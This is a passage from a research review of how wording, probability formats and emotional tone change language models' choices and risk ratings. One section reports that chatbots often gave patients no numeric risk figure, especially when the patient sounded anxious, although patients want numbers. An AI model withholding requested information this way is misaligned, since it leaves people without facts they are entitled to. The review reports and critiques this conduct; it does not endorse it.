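
The smaller gaps don't prove that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so a model that chose to gamble under loss wording had good reason to switch. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, which could have weakened the original frame. A fairer test would use cards that favoured the two options equally.

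For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained came from the outbreak scenario with the wording "400 people will die for certain". This scenario closely resembles the disease problem, which the models may have learned from their training text, but the explicit mention of death could also be the cause. With no cards, rewording a scenario within the same frame changed the gap by up to 50 points in some models, so a single vignette is a poor basis for judging a model.

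### Whether reasoning removes the effect

A model that reasons before it answers might work out that a 40% chance of failure means a 60% chance of success, and then disregard the wording. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found some support for this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between gambles based on three pairs, with the amounts as either gains or losses.

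The models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a calculator that always picks the option with the best average payoff. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were also sensitive to gain or loss wording and to the order of the options. People were less sensitive to the wording than the conversational models were.

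Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain the difference between conversational and reasoning models. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation did not replace this training. Most models came closer to the best average payoff when they gave a one-sentence explanation than a mathematical one.

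However, these results say less about description invariance than they seem to. Ge and colleagues measured sensitivity to the frame with this score:

Frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the share of answers that choose a particular gamble. If a model chooses it in 90% of answers when the outcomes are gains and 30% when they are losses, the score is 1 − |0.9 − (1 − 0.3)|, or 0.8. A perfect score requires the model to switch gambles between the two frames, which makes sense only if the loss version turns money won into money lost. In that case, a model that maximized its average outcome would switch, because the gamble with the larger average gain would become the one with the larger average loss.

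But winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same outcome. Someone who takes a safe gain but gambles to avoid a loss would also switch, and so would score perfectly for the pattern that prospect theory predicts. The study is good evidence that reasoning models calculate payoffs reliably, but weaker evidence that they would give a patient the same advice under both wordings.

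Other studies found that the frame still affected reasoning models. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode. The models chose between a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option, all with the same average payoff, on a scale from 0 for the safe option to 2 for the riskiest. In a scenario where a coach picks tactics with two minutes left in a championship game, the loss frame raised the average choice by 1.64 for o3, 1.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and 1.80 for Claude Sonnet 4 without it.

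In a scenario about changing careers, all the models took less risk when the options were framed as losses. The framing effects disappeared when Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation.

The gain and loss versions of the stories also differed in their facts. The coach's team is level in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version. A team that far behind so late in a game has good reason to gamble, so the large shift in that scenario may be good judgement. Comparing Claude's results with and without thinking is more informative, because the model and the stories were the same in both cases. Thinking made little difference in most of the scenarios.

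In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces bias. The study used 30 paired prompts from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five of them about framing. It varied how many tokens the models could use for thinking and recorded how many they used. The size of Claude Haiku 4.5's biases did not reliably change as its thinking increased from none to about 620 tokens per answer. Across four model families, reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning.

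On the framing prompts, all seven models moved in the opposite direction to people, by an average of 0.336 on a scale that runs up to 1. A test for only the human bias would have missed this. That may help explain why Knipper and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more resistant to framing than most models, although Kraishan suggests that differences in the test items and scoring could also matter. Five framing prompts are too few to settle the question. The amount of thinking was also hard to control, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero.

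Reasoning seems to help most when the answer can be calculated. Two of these studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It chose almost as a calculator would in Ge and colleagues' gambles, which state every amount and probability, but changed its advice in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' groups. The prompt in the startup scenario doesn't give the payoff, so the model can't calculate an answer and has to rely on judgement, which the wording can still influence.

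### Stable answers with unstable probabilities

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested a newer kind of system, TypeSafe AI's Jev, in September and October 2026. Jev returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text, and other software can use this output directly.

Gain or loss wording barely changed Jev's choices, but it changed the probability Jev gave to the gamble. On a version of the classic framing problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 500 answers under gain wording and in 97% under loss wording, but loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. In an adapted version, Jev always chose the sure option, and loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the gamble by about 11 points.

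Jev also returns a confidence score, which for two options is twice the higher probability minus 1. Under gain wording in the classic problem, the score was about 90%, so the sure option had a probability of about 95%. Under loss wording, the score fell to between 16% and 25%, so the probability was about 60%. Suppose a company's software acts on any answer with a score above 50% and sends the rest to an employee. Jev would choose the same option under both wordings, but the employee would review only the loss version.

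None of these framing studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Gain or loss wording may affect those models less, but the mixed results for earlier reasoning models are a reason to test them before assuming so.

### Questions that suggest an answer

Users can also frame a question by building an answer into it. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on such questions in law, medicine and finance. In one example, someone wants to sue a national chain after the branch they dealt with has closed, and asks which office to name in a small claims case. The model has to classify the legal issue. The neutral question lists the possible categories, while the suggestive one asks, "Is this a consumer question?" In the study, the correct category is courts.

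In the multiple-choice version, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral questions. When the question named the correct answer, they were right 70% to 90% of the time. When it named a wrong one, they were right 48% to 62% of the time, with accuracy rising slightly for two models and falling for the others. The wording of the question mattered more than a misleading reason attached to it. Llama 3.1 8B was right in 34.3% of cases when the question named a wrong answer, but in 76.6% when the question was neutral and only the reason was misleading.

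Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a case correctly. In the yes-or-no format, no model did so for any case. This is a strict test, because each case had at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases. The models' average accuracy on these questions was also only 52% to 61%, so many could barely do the task. Some of the labels are debatable too, since a dispute with a shop could reasonably count as a consumer matter. The changes from the neutral baseline are better evidence that suggestive questions mislead models.

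### Wording the question for a model judge

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, for example to find toxic replies. The judge's instructions may also introduce framing. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge the same material under opposite questions, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic, so that a model answering "yes" to both would contradict itself.

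The contradiction rate, averaged over four tasks, ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for Llama 3.2 1B. A judge that answered at random would contradict itself half the time, so Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model, did worse than chance. Compared with the average judge, Llama judges tended to say "yes" slightly more often and OpenAI judges tended to say "no" slightly more often. These differences were at most 2.4 percentage points, so they explain little of the inconsistency.

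Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items but only 4.3% of the grammar items. GPT-5 did so on 2.1% of the toxicity items and 10.7% of the jailbreak items, where the judge decides whether a reply gives usable help towards a forbidden goal.

Opposite questions test how well a model handles negation as well as how it reacts to framing, and the rates for the best judges may include some noise. GPT-5-mini's contradiction rate is lower than the same-prompt disagreement rate in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, although the models and tasks were different. The much higher rates for small judges are harder to explain as noise. A developer who uses a small judge could report a different share of toxic replies just by asking whether text is "non-toxic" instead of "toxic".

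## Whether the format of a probability or a statement of uncertainty changes the rating

A doctor can describe a 5% risk of death as 0.05, 1 in 20, 5 in 100 or "unlikely". Unlike gain and loss frames, these versions all name the same outcome, but people still react to them differently. Researchers have studied in some detail how language models handle probability words and p-values, but there is hardly any evidence on whether a model's severity rating changes when "5%" becomes "1 in 20".

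### How people react to number formats

People generally perceive a risk as larger when it is given as a count of cases than when it is given as a percentage. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) describe this as a common finding in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that, compared with a percentage, perceived risk was 11 percentage points higher for "x in 100", 13 points higher for "x in 1000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x".

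In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, participants judged side effects more likely when the risk was given as a frequency than as a percentage in three of four hypothetical cases. Two cases had stated risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, but participants could answer only in whole percentages, so the study could not measure reactions to very small risks well.

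Large numerators can also mislead people. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes an earlier experiment in which most participants preferred an 8-in-100 chance of winning to a 1-in-10 chance, although 8% is less than 10%. Psychologists call this denominator neglect, because people focus on the 8 and the 1 and pay too little attention to the 100 and the 10.

The same habit can make a drug look better than it is. In one comparison in *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, 5 of 100 treated patients died, as did 80 of 800 untreated patients. The drug halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but someone who compared only the 5 with the 80 would think it had cut deaths by 94%. Among participants who were poor with numbers, 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those who were good with numbers.

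The "1 in x" format also causes a problem in comparisons, because a larger x means a smaller risk. Schneider and colleagues warn that readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. They advise writers to keep the denominator the same and to give a risk in more than one format.

### One mammogram in two formats

Natural frequencies are counts that show how many people fall into each group. They are most useful when someone has to combine a test result with a base rate, meaning how common the condition is. *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning* gives a standard example in percentages. In a screening programme, 1% of the women have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.5% of women without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is:

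P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.095) ≈ 0.078

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* states nearly the same figures as counts. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900 women, 950 test positive too. The answer is now:

80 / (80 + 950) ≈ 0.078

Natural frequencies already include the base rate, so the reader only has to add and divide. This makes the calculation easier as well as changing how it looks. Rewriting the two percentages as "80 in 100" and "95 in 1,000" would not have the same advantage, because the reader would still need to account for how few women have cancer.

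People solve Bayesian problems much more often when the figures are natural frequencies instead of probabilities. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that 48% of participants in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 study solved such problems with frequencies and 22% with probabilities. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, the rates were 42% and 6% with text, and 60% and 22% with tree diagrams. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21% of 160 gynaecologists solved the mammogram problem from probabilities, and 87% could solve it after learning to translate them into natural frequencies.

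*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* found that odds worked better than counts when a patient has several tests in a row. The odds of cancer before the mammogram are 1 to 99. A positive result is about 8.4 times (80/9.5) as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without, so it multiplies the odds by 8.4 and raises the chance of cancer to 7.8%. A second positive result from an independent test of the same quality would multiply the odds by 8.4 again and raise the chance to about 42%.

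### The missing test on models

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether models' severity ratings change when the same risk in the same case is written as a percentage, a decimal, a fraction or a frequency. Zhang and colleagues collected risk ratings but stated all the odds as percentages.

We can't infer from the human results how models respond to probability formats. Denominator neglect is usually explained by people focusing on the numerator, and a model may not do the same. It might ignore the format, or react in the opposite direction because of the kinds of text in which "1 in 20" tends to appear.

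The formats at least differ as input, because a model receives each one as a different string of tokens. Models also split the same number differently. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) shows that GPT-4o receives 922,436.38 in pieces such as "922" and "436", while Gemini 2.5 Pro receives it digit by digit. The paper gives models sums in which only the punctuation changes, for example to 922.436,38. This is a good test of whether a model reads a number correctly, but it doesn't measure how serious the model would consider a risk.

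There is slightly more evidence on Bayesian problems. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, Araya (2025) gave a children's puzzle to Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. A girl has hidden a card in one of three books, and 90% of the time it is in the book next to the cat. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is in that book and 10% of the time when it is in another. The cat says the card is not in the book next to it.

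In 100 such cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat denies it in 18 of those. The card is elsewhere in the other 10, and the cat truthfully says so in 9. The cat therefore says the card is not next to it 27 times, and the card is next to it in 18 of those cases, or two-thirds.

No model used natural frequencies without being told to. DeepSeek R1 chose the right book, o3-mini chose the wrong one, and Gemini gave opposite answers in two runs. When Araya told the models to use natural frequencies, all three chose the right book, but only o3-mini counted correctly. DeepSeek R1 kept returning to percentages and put the chance at 50%. Araya calls this a bias towards symbolic reasoning, and even a "phobia" of frequencies.

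The experiment used one puzzle and one or two runs per prompt, which is too little to support such a strong label. A model could also pick the right book from the 90% figure alone. Araya stated the chances as percentages in every prompt and changed only the instructions for working out the answer, so the results don't show whether natural frequencies in the prompt would help a model as they help people.

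Older results on base rates conflict. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that models' estimates did not change with the base rate, whereas GPT-4 nearly always took a disease's rarity into account in Wang and Redelmeier's study. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at first applied Bayes' rule correctly to the mammogram problem, but elsewhere in the test both gave the incidence of the disease instead of the correct answer, 7.7%. Giving these models numbers seems to have prompted them to use a formula, but not always correctly. Today's models are much better at mathematics, so these errors are a poor guide to how they would answer.

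### Misreading a number or weighing it differently

If a model rated a case as more severe at "1 in 20" than at "5%", it might have misinterpreted one of the numbers, or the format might have affected the rating even though the model interpreted both as 5%. Researchers could distinguish these causes by prompting the model, in a separate call, to convert each version to a percentage. Software that converts every risk to one format before it reaches the model would prevent both problems, but training a model to convert numbers more accurately would fix only the first.

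People can react differently to a number and a phrase even when they interpret the probability correctly. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) offered 200 people in the UK lottery tickets that could win 200 pence. Half saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and the other half saw a phrase, such as "likely". Each participant then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket.

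When the chance was medium or high, people who saw it as a phrase asked for less than people who saw it as a number, even when they later translated the phrase into the intended number. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity, since someone who takes "likely" to mean 75% can't be sure that the speaker meant 75%.

A model might also act on a different number from the one it states for a phrase. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) therefore uses a lottery experiment to estimate the number each phrase stands for in a model's decisions, then uses those numbers to measure the model's attitude to risk.

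### What "unlikely" means to people and models

People disagree widely about what probability words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same word to mean a higher chance when the event is common.

Official definitions of words like "common" often differ from everyday usage. On European medicine labels, a "common" side effect is one that affects 1% to 10% of patients. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people on statins in which the average estimate of the risk was 34.2% with the word "common" and 8.1% with the equivalent number. In *Words or numbers?*, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and also found that people overestimated the risk of side effects when they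 read about it in words.

In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what ten verbal probability terms meant. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025) compares the chatbots' answers with European guidance and with people's average answers in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*.

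| Term | People | Average of four models | Lowest and highest model | European guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% to 6.0% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.0% to 20.5% | none |
| Possible | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8% to 55.5% | none |
| Common | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5% to 65.5% | 1% to 10% |
| Likely | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8% to 74.2% | none |
| Very likely | 84.3% | 82.2% | 77.0% to 90.0% | none |

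The models agreed closely with people and with one another on "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", but not on "possible" or "common". Jackson and colleagues conclude that models follow everyday usage more than the guidance and could therefore add to patients' misunderstandings. That conclusion is too general for "common", because Claude's 16.5% and Grok's 24.5% were closer to the guidance's upper limit than to the human average. Still, any of the four models would have given too high a figure to a patient who asked about a "common" side effect on a European label.

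Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave 19 models eleven expressions of probability without context and asked for a number from 0 to 100 for each. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and gave almost the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the others, they gave somewhat higher numbers than people. The gap seemed larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but only by about 2 points, which Petridis and colleagues treat as suggestive.

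"Possible" again caused the most disagreement. The models put it at about 51% on average and people at 37%, whereas in Jackson and colleagues' study the models' figure was lower than people's. The two studies used different models, and only Jackson and colleagues asked about medical conditions, so neither average is a safe estimate of the probability that models in general assign to "possible".

This gap can mislead both people and models. If a model writes "side effects are unlikely" for a 25% chance, a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 18% will be too reassured. If a nurse writes "sepsis is unlikely" and means 18%, a model that interprets it as 25% may rate the case as more serious than the nurse intended. Neither study tested this effect on severity ratings, because both collected only probability estimates.

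Belem and colleagues, cited by Petridis and colleagues, asked models to put a number on a speaker's confidence. The models gave the same expression a higher number when they judged the speaker's statement to be true, and this effect was much larger than in people. A model might therefore take a patient's "probably" to mean less if it judged the patient's account to be doubtful.

Context can be a more legitimate reason for a phrase's meaning to change. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, GPT-4 interpreted "low risk" as an 85% chance when asked whether an investment would rise in value, and as a 10% chance when asked whether a medicine would cause a headache. The higher figure makes some sense because a low-risk investment is one that will probably not lose money.

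### Converting a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate call what number the word stood for. If a model turns 20 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 25, the error is 5 points. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25.

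The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time, and one of them, Mistral-7B, was indistinguishable from chance. If one small model describes a risk in words and another turns the words back into a score, the system could therefore lose most of the original information.

Asking for a short explanation made most models' numbers vary less between runs, but it did not bring them closer to the numbers people gave. Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B moved further from the human averages for "possible" and "probable". In some runs, the explanation showed that the model had misinterpreted the task. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50%, and once at 90%, after confusing the direction of the scale. The open model gpt-oss-20b once rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated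 how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

The answer form or the instructions may have caused these failures, rather than the reasoning itself. The form listed the number before the explanation, so a model that filled it in from top to bottom chose its number before it wrote the explanation. The instructions were also longer and more complicated, which could have confused the model.

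### When a model gives no number

Jackson and colleagues first asked their questions as a patient might, without requiring a number. ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its answers, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. The models were more likely to omit a number when the condition was severe (odds ratio 3.25) or the patient sounded anxious (odds ratio 4.63).

Claude gave no number in 42.8% of its answers to anxious questions. If half of the questions were anxious, it must have given no number in about 19% of its answers to calm ones. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini rarely gave a number for either kind of question, so an anxious tone could not make them do so much less often.

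Declining to put a number on "possible" can be honest, because the word has no fixed meaning. But the word is no vaguer when a patient is anxious, and earlier research suggests that patients want numbers. Anxious wording led the models to give fewer figures, even though their answers were 69% longer and slightly easier to read.

When Jackson and colleagues required the models to answer with a number, the severity of the event or anxious wording significantly changed that number in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and probability term. The effect of severity has some parallel in people, who also read probability words differently depending on how serious the event is. The effect of the patient's tone is harder to justify, because the doctor who wrote "rare" meant the same thing whether or not the patient was worried.

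Newer models also vary how much they hedge. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested advice to patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm. GPT-5.4 used 1.35 hedging words per 100 words when the patient feared the treatment and 1.03 when the patient feared a rupture. Its answers were about 100 words long, so the difference is about one hedging word in every three answers, which few patients would notice.

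### Whether models register how uncertain a forecast is

A forecast has both a likelihood and a degree of uncertainty. Two tools might both estimate a patient's cancer risk at 35%, one using plenty of data and the other very little. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine models could describe both likelihood and uncertainty. Each prompt listed 100 estimates of one risk, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

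The researchers scored how well the order of a model's phrases matched the order of the true values, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. Most models chose a moderate phrase such as "somewhat certain" almost regardless of how spread out the estimates were.

When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues stated the likelihood and the amount of evidence directly in the prompt, no model improved, so misreading the list does not explain the models' difficulty. They conclude that the models struggle to put a known quantity into suitable words.

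The low scores may exaggerate the problem, though. No forecast in the test had a standard deviation above about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange description of any of them. The score also penalised models for leaving phrases unused. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

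This test concerns how models describe uncertainty, and there is little evidence on how stated uncertainty affects their decisions. For example, we don't know whether a model would rate a patient with a "20% to 60%" risk as more urgent than one with a 40% risk. Bodenberger and Thommes cite experiments in which people valued a gamble less as the range of possible chances widened. A triage model that reacted to ranges might move a patient up the queue as a precaution or down it because the evidence seemed weak. Either could be reasonable, depending on the hospital's policy.

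### Evidence just past a threshold

The clearest evidence that a small change in stated uncertainty can reverse a model's answer involves p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. Researchers often call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, although p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are almost equally strong evidence.

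*Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) tested 12 models from the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude families in August and September 2024, and later o3-mini. In its example, 52% of patients recovered with Drug A and 44% with Drug B. The prediction question asked which drug gave a new patient the better chance of recovery, and the possible answers included that this could not be determined. The decision question asked which drug doctors should prescribe. Each model answered each version 100 times.

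| Model | Predicted A, p = 0.049 | Predicted A, p = 0.051 | Advised A, p = 0.049 | Advised A, p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 |

With no earlier evidence about the drugs, the probability that Drug A is better is 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% at a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed all its predictions over this difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the models' answers changed less around 0.05 when they had to recommend a drug, but some models' recommendations changed at a different threshold instead. GPT-4o recommended Drug A 92 times at a p-value of 0.099 and 36 times at 0.101.

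Bigger and newer models were not reliably better. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, never changed its answer in these versions, while o3-mini made the error despite its reasoning. McShane and Gal had earlier found the same pattern in academic researchers, so the models may have learned it from scientific papers.

Statistical caution can't justify some of the answers. Another question asked only which of two groups in a study had lived longer on average, and the text gave the averages as 8.2 and 7.5 months, so the p-value was irrelevant. When the wording did not stress that the question was only about the study's own subjects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly 100 times with a p-value of 0.049 and never with a p-value of 0.051.

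The models Chun and Elkins tested also treated values on either side of a threshold differently, but their prompt stated the minimum credit score, which the lender wanted applied. McShane and colleagues' prompts contained no threshold, so the models supplied one. When the researchers removed the p-value in a handful of trials, GPT-4o still objected that the summary did not report whether the difference was statistically significant.

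## Whether emotional tone changes severity ratings and allocation

An emotional story may contain nothing that bears on a decision, and such stories hardly changed models' decisions in Chun and Elkins's cases with fixed rules. In tasks that leave more to judgement, emotional or loaded wording has sometimes changed how much money models give, how urgent they rate a patient's need for care, and which of two patients they favour. But many of these tests changed more than the tone, so part of the effect may be a fair response to new information.

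### Named victims and large numbers in people

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one named, described person than to a group described by statistics. In the best-known experiment, which Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007, people gave more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, than after reading figures about food shortages affecting millions. Kogut and Ritov had reported in 2005 that identifying one sick child raised the amount people were willing to give, but identifying eight sick children did not.

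People may also become numb to large numbers. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) describes a 1997 study in which people thought an intervention that saved a fixed number of lives was more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. In a 2014 study, people's positive feelings about helping weakened as the number of children in need rose from one to two to eight.

The identifiable victim effect is small at best. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 41 effects with an average correlation of 0.05, or a Cohen's d of about 0.10. A later reanalysis found signs of publication bias and put the correlation at 0.002.

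Majumder and colleagues then ran a preregistered replication of one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments, with 1,835 participants after exclusions, compared with 120 in the original. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures, and said how much of $5 they would give. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a detectable difference to the amount. The gifts were hypothetical, so an effect on real donations remains possible. But a model that strongly favours a named child may be copying charity appeals and textbooks more than how people actually give.

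### Sixteen models with $5 to give

Raiyan collected 51,955 usable answers from 16 models in March and April 2026. In the standard prompt, the model has earned $5 for completing a survey and can give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. One version describes a child such as Rokia, and the other gives statistics, such as three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

In the first experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 in response to the statistics (d = 0.223). Raiyan calls this about twice the human effect. The models differed widely, and some gave less to the named child than in response to the statistics.

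| Model | Named child | Statistics | d | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | not given | 0.41 |
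| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, gave the full $5 every time, so no story could have made them give more (a ceiling effect). When Raiyan excluded these two models, the overall d rose to 0.265.

The most extreme results in the table are less reliable than they look. Kimi K2.5's figure is based on 35 usable answers, compared with 130 for most models. GPT-5.2 gave the named child 40 cents more than the statistical group at temperature 0 and a dollar less at 0.7, so the direction of its bias depended on the temperature. Across all models, d was 0.243 at temperature 0 and 0.096 at 0.7. The second figure is about the same as the human average, so the claim of "twice the human effect" applies at temperature 0 but not at 0.7.

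Raiyan also concludes that instruction tuning strengthens the effect, based mainly on d being 0.47 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.38 for the tuned version. However, the gap in dollars grew only from $0.86 to $0.99. The rest of the rise in d came about because the tuned model's answers varied less. Dividing each gap by its d gives a typical spread of about $1.83 for the base model and $0.72 for the tuned one.

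Even the comparison in dollars is uncertain, because the tuned model always gave the named child $5, the maximum, and might have given more if allowed. Raiyan's evidence about tuning comes from a single usable pair of base and tuned models, since the only other base model, Llama 3 8B, often failed to answer in the required form, and its tuned version gave $5 to everyone.

### What the stories add besides emotion

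The two texts in the first experiment differ in more than tone. The Rokia text includes a promise that the gift will change her life for the better and a list of the food, education and medical care it will help provide. The statistical text describes only the need. A donor who cares about results could therefore reasonably prefer to give to Rokia without an emotional reaction to her story.

The effect was larger in another experiment, which varied where the victims lived (d between 0.99 and 1.26). The named children were dangerously underweight and might die without treatment, while the statistics mixed serious illness with broader problems such as poverty and poor access to healthcare. The larger effect may come from the children's greater danger as well as their richer stories. Models also gave slightly more to Emily from the United States ($4.08) than to Rokia from Mali ($3.80), although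 Rokia was the same age and weighed less. GPT-OSS-20B accounted for much of that difference.

A name by itself did not make the models more generous. Stating that a child was seven years old raised the average gift by 38 cents. Adding the child's sex, name and home town then lowered it to $3.27, and a full life story brought it back up to $3.62. Age suggests that a child is vulnerable, so even the 38-cent increase may not have come from identifying the child.

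One experiment changed the emotional context but not the description of the victims. Before the donation question, the models either named the feelings that words such as "baby" and "home" evoked or solved five arithmetic problems. They gave a named child $3.35 after the feelings task and $2.84 after the arithmetic, while donations in response to statistics barely changed. This is better evidence that tone matters, because neither task contained information about the victims. But without a neutral task for comparison, it isn't clear whether the feelings task raised donations or the arithmetic lowered them.

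Most of Raiyan's prompts also told the model it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". Most models could define the identifiable victim effect when asked, and Rokia comes from the best-known study of it, so some models may have acted out the expected result, as gpt-oss-120B seemed to do when a prompt named the framing effect. Software that reviews grant applications would have different instructions and might not show the same preference.

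### One child, eight children and three million

To test for numbing, Raiyan varied the number of hungry children from one to three million. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, a drop of 28%. The number of children explained only 6% of the variation in gifts, and it had no effect on the gifts of some models, including Qwen3-235B. A prompt about one child could include a name and age, while one about 100,000 gave only the number and the country. Part of the drop may therefore come from leaving out the name.

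In a separate experiment, models gave almost the same amount to one fully described child ($3.598) as to eight ($3.594). Describing the children in detail raised gifts to both, with a slightly larger increase for the group. This differs from Kogut and Ritov's result, in which identification raised gifts only to the single child.

Raiyan treats equal giving as neglect of numbers, and holds that a rational donor's gifts should rise with the number of victims, ideally in proportion. But nobody can do that with $5, since a donor who gave one cent for one child would have to give $30,000 for three million. A careful donor considers how much good the $5 does. If a meal costs the same in a small famine as in a large one, $5 buys the same number of meals in both, so an equal gift is reasonable. A smaller gift to the larger famine is harder to defend, although a donor might expect a large crisis to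 attract more aid from governments.

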